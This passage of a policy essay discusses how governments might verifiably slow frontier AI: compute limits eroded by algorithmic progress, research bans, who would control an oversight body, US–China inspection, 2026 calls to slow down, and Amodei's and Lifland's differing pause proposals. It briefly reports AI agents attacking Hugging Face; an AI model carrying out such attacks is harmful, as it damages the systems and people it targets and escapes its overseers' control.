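Algorithms are improving quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of six each year. By contrast, the IAEA's benchmark for a possible bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and that amount hardly changes. If it shrank as fast as the compute requirement, it would be under 700 grams after two years. At the same rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in about two and a half years. The small hidden cluster that could not break MIRI's upper limit could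 then train such a model in two weeks.

Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research as well. Their treaty would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and officials would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. They say the restrictions would be narrow. American law offers a partial precedent, since it has treated some information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment of its creation. But much AI research is ordinary computer science that people can do on a laptop and publish the same day. The compute limit may not hold for three years without the research ban, but the ban would require governments to decide which ideas people may work on, and that would probably be harder to defend in a democracy than inspecting data centres.

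### Who would hold the power?

A body that can decide who gets chips or who may train a model would have enormous power. A government could use inspections to spy on a rival's companies, or use safety as a reason to keep poorer countries behind. Pakistan raised the second concern at the UN in September, when it supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

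Trager and colleagues want the board to include countries with and without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because a smaller group of governments can change the rules faster. They admit that their treaty creates some routes to authoritarian control but think the present course is more dangerous.

They have a point about the present course, since no foreign government had a say when Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. Still, a council of two would make that kind of decision permanent and global. The NPT gave five countries a privileged position in exchange for a promise to disarm, and other members have complained for decades that the five have not kept it. A training treaty that offered everyone else only a promise of future access would invite the same resentment. Checks that reveal only whether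 a chip is busy would at least limit the spying.

### Would the United States and China agree?

In March 2026 Chatham House argued that neither the United States nor China would accept an enforceable agreement. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it gains little from a binding commitment. China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential model parameters and training methods.

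The Chinese objection is easier to meet, because inspectors can count chips and check whether they are in use without seeing a model. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted more intrusive checks under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, when each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. But missiles are larger and easier to count than chips. Both countries also had plenty of missiles, whereas China has far less computing power than the United States, so a freeze at present levels would lock in its disadvantage.

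It is also unclear what Washington would offer. An NPT-style bargain gives chips to countries that accept inspection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". American policy in the autumn was similar. Keeping the controls may be sensible if the aim is to stay ahead, but it rules out the most valuable reward. China's only reasons to accept limits would then be fear of the technology or a desire for the United States to slow down. The second is at least plausible for a country that is behind.

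The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the September agreement, and neither quoted passage mentions limits or inspections.

### The autumn's calls to slow down

Other governments went further in September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted compulsory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. At the UN, President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a convention on AI.

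The heads of the four biggest American laboratories had already endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, within nine hours of each other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump. They noted that any laboratory could slow down alone at any time, yet the companies' proposals depended on the others joining in and, to some extent, on government rules.

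Trump responded with a voluntary accord, which he and company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that the signatories committed to internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, but that none of this is legally binding. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

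#### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. Amodei argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposed embedding evaluators at each company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

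The November essay called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei proposed a law that would let the US government block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day that this was not enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time each measure would buy before AI could do all AI research, and before it could do nearly all office work:

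| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they assume companies would apply each waiting period throughout. The comparison is more useful than the exact figures, because it shows that a company does not slow down much if it postpones a training run but lets its AI agents continue research.

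Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international deal. He thinks the United States should pause AI research now, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

The disagreement is mainly about how long safety research needs. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a big difference, the United States might get much of the benefit by acting alone, though it would have to give up most or all of its lead. Domestic pacing would only postpone the problem if Lifland is right. The warning from AISI's directors about safety techniques somewhat supports Lifland's view, but it does not show how many years a solution would take. The US president's opposition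 to limits is an obstacle to both approaches. Public opinion may be more favourable, since an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House concludes that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster, when doing nothing becomes worse for governments than cooperating. It does not claim that every crisis would bring such progress, and it argues from past cases that crises tend to activate mechanisms that already exist. Regulators had institutions to build on after the 2008 financial crash, and governments strengthened their national cyber authorities after the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. The response to COVID-19, by contrast, was disjointed and largely improvised.

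The events of 2026 fit this argument fairly well. The Hugging Face attack frightened company leaders and helped prompt many calls for restraint. But it injured nobody, and the US government responded with a voluntary accord and a warning channel.

Governments have sometimes agreed on treaties without a disaster to prompt them. In 1987 they agreed to phase down the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, before most of the expected harm had occurred. But scientists could measure the damage and industry was developing substitutes, and frontier AI has no equivalent of either. The Biological Weapons Convention is another example, but it still has no inspectors.

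Relying on a crisis to prompt action is dangerous. The first disaster might be too large to recover from, or governments might blame the wrong country for it. If an attack seemed to come from a Chinese laboratory, the United States might retaliate and speed up its own programme. Frightened legislators could also pass bad laws that last for decades.

Chatham House therefore wants governments to prepare now by drafting treaties, giving testing institutes formal emergency powers, deciding in advance what would trigger those powers, and setting up ways to shut down a model quickly. Verification should rank higher among these preparations. Diplomats can finish a treaty text in weeks if leaders are frightened enough, but engineers can't design, test and install monitoring devices on millions of chips in that time. If the crisis came before those devices were ready, the United States and China could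 sign a limit on training but have no good way to check each other's compliance.
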